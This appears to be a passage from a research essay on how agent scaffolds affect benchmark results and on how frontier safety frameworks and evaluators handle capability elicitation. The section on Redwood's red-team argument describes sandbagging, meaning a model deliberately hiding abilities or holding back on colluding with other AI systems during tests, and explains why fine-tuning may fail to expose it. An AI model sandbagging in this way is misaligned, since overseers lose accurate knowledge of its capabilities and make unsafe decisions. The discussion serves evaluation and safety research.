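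The strongest claim for scaffolds comes from Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records accuracy and cost. For most benchmarks, it runs models in a general scaffold and in one built for that benchmark. *Just a Wrapper?* (Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, 2026) found that switching to the specialised scaffold could, in the best cases, make the same accuracy about 100 times cheaper, and that scaffolds explained more of the variation in results than models did.

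They reached the second conclusion with a regression, which estimates how much of the variation in an outcome goes along with each of several factors. If $a$ is an agent's accuracy on a benchmark and $c$ is the cost of the run, the starting equation is

$$\log\frac{a}{1-a} = \alpha_{\text{benchmark}} + \beta \log c + \varepsilon.$$

The left side stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 94% to 95% counts for more than one from 50% to 51%. The constant $\alpha$ accounts for differences in benchmark difficulty, $\beta$ is the effect of spending more, and $\varepsilon$ is the unexplained remainder. This equation explained about 52% of the variation, after a correction for the number of variables. Gundlach and colleagues then found that adding a constant for each scaffold improved the fit more than adding one for each model.

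Most of these scaffolds ran on only one benchmark, which weakens the analysis. A specialised scaffold's constant has to fit the results on that benchmark alone, while a model's constant has to fit its results on all of them, even though the model may be good at programming and bad at browsing the web. The regression therefore gives scaffolds more freedom to match the data. Gundlach and colleagues included the benchmarks from the start, which keeps a scaffold from getting credit for an easy benchmark but doesn't remove this advantage. The cost term may also absorb some of the differences between models, since stronger models usually cost more to run.

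In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analyzed the leaderboard more flexibly, using nearly 30,000 individual runs and allowing a model's advantage to differ between benchmarks and scaffolds. They found roughly even odds that scaffolds varied more than models overall. But scaffolds strongly affected which tasks an agent solved, and there was an 84% probability that this task-by-task variation was larger for scaffolds than for models. Two scaffolds can therefore have similar total scores but succeed at different tasks.

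Model rankings can also change with the scaffold. On GAIA, Gundlach and colleagues measured a rank correlation of $\tau = 0.17$ between the general scaffold and a specialised one. The chance that two randomly chosen models keep the same order under both scaffolds is $(1 + \tau)/2$, or about 58%, compared with 50% if the rankings were unrelated.

### Token counts and reruns

Vats and Golev (2026) compared general programming scaffolds directly. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, they ran two Chinese models in three scaffolds on the same 50 command-line tasks, once each.

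| Scaffold | Solved, Qwen 3.6 Plus | Solved, MiniMax M2.5 | Tokens per solved task, Qwen | Tokens per solved task, MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,142 | 36,950 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 841,201 | 843,286 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,147,740 | 1,546,977 |

With the same model, success rates differed between scaffolds by at most 8 points, and the confidence interval for that largest gap ran from zero to 18 points. Tokens per solved task differed about 40-fold.

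The 40-fold figure may be partly an accounting error. Goose with Qwen solved 24 of the 50 tasks, so it used about 13,500 tokens per task. That is roughly 750 for each of its 18 turns, which is very few for an agent that resends its history every turn. Goose reported only one total, and Vats and Golev list differences in token accounting as a possible cause of the gap. Without Goose, the gap falls to about 1.4 times for Qwen and 1.8 times for MiniMax.

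Running each combination only once is also a problem, because agents don't solve exactly the same tasks every time. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) therefore measured how much scores changed when they reran the same model in the same scaffold. They tested seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5, in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold that provides only a command line and never shortens the history.

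On the 45 hardest problems in SWE-bench Verified, a rerun changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median. Switching scaffolds also changed 13%, and switching models changed 26%. If a share $f$ of $n$ tasks changes outcome, and each change is equally likely to be a gain or a loss, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{f}{n}}.$$

With $f = 0.13$ and $n = 45$, the standard deviation of the difference between two identical runs is 5.4 percentage points, so they will often differ by five points. If Vats and Golev's agents varied as much, the 8-point gap on their 50 tasks is only about 1.6 standard deviations.

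Liu and Han also ran four of the models on 445 other problems from the benchmark, which made the comparisons much more precise. They could show that eight of the twelve differences between pairs of scaffolds were no larger than 5 points. Averaged over the four models, the scores for Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, even though Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step and mini-SWE-agent sends about 800.

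The two clear exceptions both involved OpenCode. With Qwen3.8-27B, it scored 8 to 9 points below the other scaffolds on the larger set. Claude Code prompted the model to continue when a reply reached the length limit, but OpenCode didn't, and 33 of the 34 attempts that ended at that limit failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hardest problems, but by less than 2 on the larger set.

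The scaffold's effect on cost depended on the model. For Opus 5.5 on the hardest problems, the most expensive scaffold cost 8% more per attempt than the cheapest. For GLM-5.3-Flash, it cost three to four times as much, with no detectable gain in problems solved.

Liu and Han ran everything offline because the DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the real fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts during early runs with web access.

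### Reconciling the results

| Study | Scaffolds compared | Effect on success | Effect on cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | General, including the companies' own | No significant difference | Not measured |
| Epoch AI | General | Up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking | Not reported |
| Starace | General, with unequal tools | Up to 28 points, or 23 if interrupted runs count as wrong | Elaborate scaffolds made fewer tool calls |
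| Gundlach and colleagues | General against specialised | Most specialised scaffolds raised accuracy | Up to about 100 times |
| Vats and Golev | General | 0 to 8 points | About 40 times, or under 2 without Goose |
| Liu and Han | General | Mostly within 5 points, with exceptions of 8 to 14 | From under 1.1 to 4 times |

Separating success from cost resolves some of the disagreement. The 100-fold and 40-fold figures are about cost, and neither implies that an agent can do anything new. A cheaper scaffold still helps someone with a fixed budget, because it allows more attempts. If an agent solves a task 20% of the time and a new scaffold costs a quarter as much, the user can make four independent attempts for the price of one, with a $1 - 0.8^4$, or 59%, chance of at least one success.

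*Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, shows the same contrast between success and cost. Scaffolds running GPT-5.5 scored from 19.1% to 24.0%. Codex scored only 3.3 points higher than Cursor, another programming product, but its runs cost about $570 in total, compared with about $180 for Cursor. Liu and Han point out that the scores of twelve models in a single scaffold spanned 16.8 points on this benchmark, more than three times the range across scaffolds.

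A specialised scaffold can also help more than a general one. Gundlach and colleagues found that a scaffold built for a scientific programming benchmark made every model more accurate and cheaper to run on that benchmark. The scaffold has the model debug its own code. Part of such a gain may come from the builders' knowledge of the benchmark, so it might not carry over to other tasks. METR, Vats and Golev, and Liu and Han compared general scaffolds and found smaller differences in success.

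The effect of changing a scaffold probably depends most on how well the original one worked. Many of the largest gaps involve a scaffold that failed for a mundane reason, such as tools the model couldn't call or replies that were cut off. Liu and Han cite a comparison in which five scaffolds running the same model differed by up to 27.4 points. In that study, one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. Getting a general scaffold to work properly with a given model can add tens of points, while replacing a working one with another usually changes success on programming tasks by a few points.

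### Does the gap shrink as models improve?

None of these averages shows whether scaffolds are becoming more or less important. People on an AI safety forum argued about this in 2025, after a researcher claimed that companies were creating an overhang by moving on to new models before they understood the old ones. The researcher argued mainly that people knew far more about using language models than they had three years earlier, so in another three years they would probably know how to get much more out of the models of 2025.

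Opponents replied that companies were already using reinforcement learning to draw out much of the ability that was easy to reach. METR's 2024 experiment supported them, since OpenAI's training had improved performance more than METR's scaffolds had. One opponent asked for examples of useful tasks that current models were failing at but could do with better elicitation, and received only a list of techniques. Another conceded that reasoning models had revealed unused ability, but said it lay in training methods rather than scaffolds.

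The late-2026 results for the strongest models mostly favour the opponents. In Liu and Han's tests, Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the 45 hardest problems in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On the larger set, its scores in the three scaffolds were within about 2 points, while those of Qwen3.8-27B, a much weaker model, differed by up to 9. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) cites another benchmark, Harness-Bench, where weaker models were also more sensitive to the scaffold. Epoch AI observed the same pattern.

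A ceiling effect may explain part of this. Opus 5.5 solved between 93.1% and 95.1% of the problems in the larger set, so no scaffold could have added many points. Going from the lowest score to the highest would remove more than a quarter of the failures, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The results on the hardest problems are better evidence, because the model failed on about a fifth of them.

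Starace's experiment is the best evidence for the other side. Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. On the easier GAIA questions, this was true of Anthropic's models when interrupted runs were left out, with gaps of 25 points for Haiku, the smallest model, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. One explanation is that a strong model can use an elaborate scaffold on a hard task, while a weak model fails with any scaffold. But GPT-5.5 is also strong, and its gap was small. The unequal tools and missing reasoning mode also affect all these figures. The large gains for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 are better controlled, but the baseline scaffold was deliberately plain.

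Whether the gap between scaffolds shrinks as models improve depends on which scaffolds are compared. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) reports tests of five scaffolds on four very small models, with 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters. The gap between the best and worst scaffold didn't shrink with model size, and was 65 points for the smallest model and 78 for the largest. But one scaffold's lead over a competitor called pi fell from 49 points to 7.5, because pi improved so much with a better model. The choice between two decent scaffolds therefore came to matter less, though picking the worst one still lowered scores a lot. Models this small may behave quite differently from the ones that worry evaluators.

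Training may also make a model dependent on particular scaffolds. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which models fine-tuned on records from one scaffold scored up to 29 points lower when moved to another. *Finding the Right Fit* cites a method for running reinforcement learning inside existing scaffolds, which raised the same model's score by 0.6 points in Qwen Code, its developer's own scaffold, and by 22.6 points in Codex, perhaps because the developer had already trained the model for Qwen Code. Gundlach and colleagues expect companies to develop models and scaffolds together in this way, and think scaffolds will remain at least as important as they are now. Opus 5.5 is a counterexample so far, since it did as well in two scaffolds built by outsiders as in Anthropic's own.

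One participant in the forum debate suggested testing directly whether the best models from 6, 12 or 18 months earlier could, with maximum elicitation, match current ones. Nobody has run that test in full, but two results come close for programming. Liu and Han cite a study of 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold, which found that newer releases did not significantly improve the same model's performance and nearly doubled its token use. In Liu and Han's own tests, Opus 5 did about as well in a year-old release of Claude Code as in the current one. A year of work on scaffolds had therefore produced little measurable gain on these tasks, while new models had improved a great deal.

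Programming is also where companies have trained their models hardest and where tests give clear feedback. Both sides of the debate accepted that models might have more unused ability in messier work. Anthropic let a model run a small shop and attributed many of its poor decisions to a lack of scaffolding. Comparisons so far have mostly used tasks with one checkable result, so they can't show whether Anthropic was right. Time horizons won't settle the question soon either, because METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

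## What elicitation standards now ask of evaluators

A good team usually gains little by swapping one working scaffold for another but may gain a lot if it can retrain the model. Evaluators therefore have to decide whose efforts to account for in a test. AI companies have published their answers since September 2023, when Anthropic released the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework that bases the company's precautions on what a model can do.

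### From fixed amounts of effort to named attackers

Anthropic's first standard for elicitation specified an amount of effort. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the early testing method used 1% of compute for elicitation and left a sixfold buffer between the tested model and the threshold of danger. If the 1% refers to training compute, it was reasonable, because it would have covered most of the techniques in Davidson and colleagues' survey that needed further training. But some techniques in the survey improved performance by more than a sixfold increase in training compute would, so discovering one such technique after the test could have used up the whole buffer.

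OpenAI published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind (2024) issued its first Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. That month, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to write similar frameworks. In its elicitation guidelines, also from 2024, METR asks evaluators to allow for "plausible" later improvements. METR describes the guidelines as priorities for approximating an agent's full potential and checks that the evaluation is valid.

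Anthropic dropped both of its numbers in October 2024. Its evaluators would instead match the expected efforts of potential adversaries and estimate informally how further scaling and research would change a model's results. It explained that specific methods go out of date and that the science of evaluation couldn't yet support a precise buffer.

Anthropic also reviewed its first year under the policy and found that some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques (Anthropic, 2026), such as chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons in writing, and best-of-N, in which the model produces several answers and the evaluator keeps the best. In one domain, Anthropic hadn't explicitly designed the evaluations to establish the sixfold buffer. It thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low, and said it had begun tracking such gaps systematically.

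Developers rarely admit that their own tests for dangerous abilities left out known techniques. Written reasoning, one of the techniques missing from Anthropic's tests, had been part of the ReAct loop since 2022. But Anthropic's admission doesn't include scores for the same tests with the missing techniques added, so it is unknown how much they would have changed the results.

Lack of time may have contributed. The policy called for testing every three months, and the latest round had finished three days late while teams refined their elicitation. Anthropic extended the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation".

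### What the wording requires

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of twelve companies as of December 2025. The frameworks of seven companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42, Microsoft and Amazon, cover elicitation. METR found nothing on it in those of Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA. The table gives the operative words from six of the seven, from Anthropic's later revision and from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

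| Document | Operative words | Whose efforts the test should match |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | "resources that a realistic attacker would have access to" | Realistic attackers, including thieves of the model |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | "significant effort into investigating" the case for risk | Not stated for elicitation |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | "the best presently-available scaffolds" | The adversary in OpenAI's threat model |
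| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | "systems that will likely be produced with the model" | People likely to build on the model |
| Microsoft | "extrapolated out to those available to actors in threat models" | The attackers in each threat model |
| Meta | tools "that a particular threat actor might seek to leverage" | A particular attacker, using current tools |
| Amazon | "maximal capability evaluations" | Nobody in particular: the model's outer limits |
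| EU code of practice | "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation" | The best current evaluators |

A threat model describes who might cause a particular harm and how. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how to approximate what such an adversary could get from an AI model. Evaluators use the most capable settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses dangerous requests, and the best scaffolds available. OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", the position Barnett and Thiergart argued for.

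OpenAI adjusts this effort to the access it expects people to have, and gives fine-tuning as an example of what to do if it plans to release the weights. That passage doesn't mention theft, but Anthropic's version 2.2 told evaluators to assume that attackers might steal the weights or get around the safety training. It also told them to do at least basic fine-tuning for following instructions, using tools and reducing refusals.

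Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and the main text of version 3.4 has no comparable passage. The company writes that it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. It is more specific about which attackers developers should consider. For known chemical and biological weapons, it recommends that developers make a strong argument about the risk from individuals and relatively small teams. For new weapons of this kind, the attacker is a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. Once AI can automate most research, the attackers include teams backed by leading states. In every case, the argument has to cover theft of the model's weights.

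These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't commit to meeting them on its own. It also publishes a framework, separate from the policy, to comply with SB 53, a California law that requires large developers to describe how they assess catastrophic risks.

Google DeepMind's wording is looser. In version 3.0 of its framework, evaluators "seek to" give the model suitable scaffolding and aim to match the systems people will probably build, which might not include the best system a determined attacker could build. Version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) followed in April.

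The EU code defines its standard by technique and doesn't specify an attacker. Companies that sign it commit to minimising both under-elicitation and deception by the model during tests, using methods such as fine-tuning and adjusting the scaffold, tools and computation per task. On paper this is among the most demanding standards in the table, but it is hard to enforce. Liu and Han found that the best scaffold differs from model to model, so a regulator would need to know which scaffold was best for the model at the time of the test.

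### Comparing a new model with an old one

Companies don't run the full set of tests on every model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report on emerging practice at its member companies, describes three kinds of assessment, and weak elicitation affects each differently.

- A relative capability assessment compares a new model with one that evaluators have already judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks, for example, the developer may conclude that it is safe too.
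- A bottleneck assessment tests for one ability that experts think an attacker would need, such as guiding a novice through laboratory work.
- A threat simulation has people carry out a large part of an attack in a harmless form, some with the model and some without it, and measures how much the model helps.

The relative assessment takes little effort, but if evaluators under-elicited the first model and wrongly judged it safe, they will also judge every later model that scores below it safe on the basis of that mistake. G42, a technology company, has a rule of this kind in its framework. The company presumes that its own model is below a danger threshold if the model does worse on relevant public benchmarks than another organisation's model that an evaluation has placed definitively below that threshold.

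The Forum recommends prompting the two models consistently, so that a difference in scores reflects a difference between the models. But the same scaffold may suit one model much better than the other. ARC Prize's standard scaffold, for example, suited GPT-6 Astra poorly.

If the evaluator in a bottleneck assessment fails to elicit an ability the model has, a barrier appears to be still in place. A threat simulation partly avoids this problem because the participants do the eliciting, so it directly measures what people like them can get from the model. The result doesn't extend to people with more skill or time.

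### How much margin to add

An evaluator who can't try everything an attacker might try can add a safety margin to the score instead. METR's example protocol from 2024 suggests this, to allow for improvements by the developer before the next test or by malicious or reckless outsiders, particularly if someone steals the weights. If $s$ is the measured score, $m$ the margin and $L$ the score at which the model becomes dangerous, the model passes only if

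$$s + m < L.$$

The difficulty is choosing the margin, $m$. METR, formerly ARC Evals, ran its experiment on GPT-4 partly to find out how large the margin should be. It measured gains of 8 points from better scaffolds and 26 points from OpenAI's post-training.

Suppose a model scores 30% on a set of dangerous tasks, and the danger threshold is 50%. If outsiders can at most build a better scaffold, the evaluator adds 8 points and the model passes at 38%. If someone might steal the weights and retrain the model, the evaluator adds 26 points and the model fails at 56%. The result depends on what the evaluator assumes outsiders can do. Anthropic's version 2.2 would have required the evaluator to consider theft, but an evaluator following OpenAI's wording might not if the company planned to keep the weights private.

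Both verdicts are less certain than they look. METR's scores had errors of about 6 points, except the base model's, which had an error of 2. If the new model's score also has an error of 6 and all the errors are independent, the first total could plausibly be as high as 48% and the second as low as 47%. At those values the first verdict would still hold, by two points, but the second would not.

Adding the gains is also a simplification, since a technique that lifts one model from 5% to 30% may not add 25 points to another. If the technique instead multiplies the odds of success, here by about eight, it would lift a model that starts at 30% to 78%. The two methods agree for the scaffold because METR's gain also started from 30%.

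OpenAI gained the 26 points by turning a raw text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. Someone who stole the finished model would already have that gain, and could add as much again only if training on dangerous tasks worked about as well as all of OpenAI's post-training had. Dangerous tasks may leave more room for improvement, though, as METR suspected. The figure applies best when evaluators test an early version of a model, as they did with GPT-4.

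The main objection to margins is that a company that used a large one for every risk would apply expensive safeguards to many models that don't need them. With the danger line at 50%, a margin of 8 points stops any model that scores 42% or more, and a margin of 26 points lowers that threshold to 24%. Anthropic gave up its fixed buffer because it couldn't justify any particular size, and nobody has since published figures like METR's for a wide range of dangerous tasks.

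### When a red team can stand in for an attacker

Most of the frameworks in the table assume that the company's testers can get as much out of a model as an attacker could. A Redwood Research post examines when that assumption holds. It separates two problems that evaluators often treat together: how much a person might get out of a model, and how much the model might do by itself that it didn't show in the test.

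For the first problem, a red team (testers who play the attacker) stands in for the real adversary. If the team is at least as capable as the adversary, the test gives an upper bound on what the adversary could do. Redwood's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone terrorists. The contractors probably outnumber such terrorists and are probably more skilled. When someone publishes a better scaffold, both sides can read about it, so the team keeps its advantage.

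The argument fails if the adversary is the whole machine-learning research community, which will go on inventing methods for years. Redwood doubts that any developer can build a stand-in for it. A test can therefore bound a model's capabilities only under current conditions. The developer can repeat the test as methods improve, but it can restrict access after a worse result only if the model has stayed on its servers. Once the weights are public or stolen, it can't take the model back.

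By the same reasoning, 100 contractors are a poor substitute for a state's intelligence service. The opponents described in Anthropic's recommendations get stronger as models become more capable, so red teams are likely to lose their advantage as the stakes rise.

The second problem is that the model may underperform in the test. It may refuse, imitate an average person or deliberately hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging. One remedy is to fine-tune the model on some dangerous tasks and test it on others. The argument for this has three steps:

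1. If the model would hold back on the test tasks, it would also hold back on the training tasks.
2. Training penalises poor performance, so holding back there earns a lower reward.
3. Training therefore removes the habit, and the model does its best on the test.

Each step can fail. If a developer randomly splits ten dangerous tasks evenly between the training and test groups, and a model holds back only on colluding with other AI systems, there is a 50% chance that this task will be in the test group, where training can't correct the model's behavior. The penalty may also be misdirected if the model learns by copying people. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did, so training an agent to work like a person could make it worse at such problems.

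When Redwood wrote its post, at least one model generation ago, it thought the models of the time could barely reason their way to sandbagging. OpenAI lists sandbagging among the abilities it is still learning to measure. It plans to use an elicitation method that overcomes sandbagging or, failing that, to set a conservative upper bound based on results where the model didn't hold back.

### Bounties, retesting and forecasts

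If a company's own testers can't match everyone outside, it can pay outsiders to help. Petrov and Volkov propose elicitation bounties, which are prizes for getting the best performance from AI on a set of tasks. Their first hacking contest had a prize pool of $7,500, and several entrants beat the organisers' expectations. They note that hundreds of hacking contests are already held each year, and think modest funding could add an AI category to many of them.

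The low price leaves out some of the cost of building the agents. The developers of CAI, one of the best agents, had spent about 500 hours on its scaffold. Even the entire prize pool would have paid them only $15 an hour, so the contest mostly benefited from work already done for other reasons. Recruitment was also uneven. Petrov and Volkov invited nine startups that build hacking agents, none of which accepted, and two leading AI companies, one of which took part. CAI's company and several individuals entered without an invitation.

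A bounty also needs tasks that strangers can safely attempt. Hacking contests qualify, but a public prize for the best help with a biological weapon is too dangerous to offer. Unless outsiders get early access to a model, a bounty reveals hidden ability only after release. The winning scaffold may also help attackers if its developers publish it.

Anthropic has a related goal for its safeguards. Once AI can automate research, the company wants its internal red team to be better at finding jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety training) than all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Developers could test their elicitation the same way, by comparing their own best score with the best that bounty hunters achieve.

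Developers who retest a model after release accept that the first test will miss something. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers watch agent leaderboards such as GAIA and SWE-bench, along with GitHub, Reddit and new papers, and reassess a model when somebody finds a better way to use it. OpenAI already commits to monitoring elicitation methods and reassessing "as needed". Anthropic plans a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly available models. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind committed to repeating its assessment when a later version of a model had meaningful new capabilities. That rule wouldn't obviously apply when an outsider builds a new scaffold around an unchanged model.

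Even if evaluators test every six months, a technique that appears at a random time will go untested for three months on average. Leaderboards don't reliably show when scaffolds have improved, because higher scores can also come from better models, larger budgets or leaked answers, and because criminals and intelligence services don't post their scaffolds there.

Evaluators can try to remove the delay by forecasting how much unused ability a model has before anyone finds it. Goemans and colleagues think this is most promising for gains from extra computation per task, which seem to follow regular curves. Gains from scaffolds are harder to extrapolate, and Goemans and colleagues concede that companies can't yet base safety decisions on such forecasts. Petrov and Volkov's forecast for their own contest, for example, was too low.

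### Rules for systems as well as models

Goemans and colleagues also argue that better tests of models won't be enough. They sort the gains that don't come from the base model into three kinds: more computation when the model runs, better systems around it, and restricted assets. Restricted assets are things the developer never had, such as classified data or a government's unpublished list of software flaws, so no developer can test what a model would do with them, however large its elicitation budget. They suggest working with national security agencies, but warn that results from one agency's assets may not apply to another's.

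To address scaffolds, the paper proposes rules for companies that build products on models. If a programming assistant or general agent is much more capable than the model inside it, its builder is in the best position to test it and should take some responsibility for the risk. The rules wouldn't cover most products, such as language-learning apps, because they add nothing dangerous to the models they use. The few products that do would be difficult to find among so many. The rules would also have been hard to apply to Auto-GPT, because users had made tens of thousands of copies of it.

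If gains come from running a model for longer, cloud companies could look for unusual bursts of computation together with signs of dangerous content. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge serious legal and privacy obstacles to this, and doubt that harmful use would always require enough computation to stand out.

The paper also considers the objection that the base model remains the real constraint. Many of the most impressive systems, including Big Sleep, a Google agent that found a previously unknown software flaw, used models at or near the frontier. If the base model is the constraint, testing and controlling those models deals with most of the danger. Liu and Han's tests support the objection, since changing the model mattered more than changing the scaffold.

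Goemans and colleagues reply that the number of dangerous actors can grow even if the best possible performance still depends on the best model. As cheaper models improve and people learn to use them well, more people can reach a level of performance that once required a frontier model. They cite DeepSeek-V3.2, an openly available model that beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. This is a good argument for watching systems built on open models, but it doesn't answer the objection for the strongest models. Goemans and colleagues accept that rules for models should stay in place.

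### What companies do and disclose

Recent decisions suggest that companies now rely less on proving that a model lacks an ability. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI treats all three models in the family as High risk for both cybersecurity and biological and chemical weapons, and applies safeguards to match. A better scaffold can't change that classification, but it could still matter for thresholds that OpenAI believes the models haven't reached, such as High for AI self-improvement. A model reaches that level when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

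The following month, OpenAI went further with Astra, a model it hadn't yet released. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, after internal tests and expert assessments, the company couldn't rule out that Astra had Critical ability in cybersecurity. One way a model can meet that level is by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. Anthropic had described a similar difficulty in February. It decided that Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that such judgements were becoming more subjective than it would like. It had therefore committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

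A company that takes precautions whenever it can't rule out a danger depends less on perfect elicitation. This approach works only if the company recognises how little it can rule out from a test that doesn't find a dangerous capability. Outsiders need details of the test to judge whether the company has recognised this.

Under the frameworks, developers commit to publishing few of those details. OpenAI commits to publishing the scope of its testing, the evaluations for each category of risk and the reasons for its decision, though it may summarise or redact them. It doesn't specifically commit to publishing the scaffold, the number of attempts or the token budget, which anyone would need to compare an outsider's score with OpenAI's. Anthropic must document evaluations and their results in its Risk Reports, but it isn't specifically required to describe the elicitation.

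METR's 2024 study shows that fuller disclosure is practical. It names the exact model versions, describes each scaffold, gives the token budget and shows how success changed at smaller budgets. It also reports how little time the team spent on prompts for the base model, so readers can see which score to trust least. METR could publish so much partly because its tasks were mostly harmless. A company testing whether a model can help with biological weapons has good reason to withhold the tasks and prompts, but disclosing the number of attempts, the token budget and the hours of work would reveal very little to an attacker.

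A trusted reviewer can read material that would be dangerous to publish. Anthropic's policy provides for outside reviewers who receive a nearly unredacted Risk Report and publish their own assessment. They must know how evaluations can mislead and have no financial interest in the company. But Anthropic requires a full review only when a report is significantly redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research, or when the trust that oversees the company asks for one. The reviewers also assess a document, so they can question weak elicitation but can't try better methods themselves.

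Embedded assessors may be able to do more. In autumn 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it was giving a METR team "employee-like access". It was also in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models.

Embedded outside teams could measure the elicitation gap in a company's private tests for dangerous abilities, which other outsiders can't do. With enough access, a team could run the same model on the same private tasks with its own scaffold, then report its score and the company's, along with the budget behind each. The team will still have far less time than the model's users, so a small gap would be weaker evidence than a large one.
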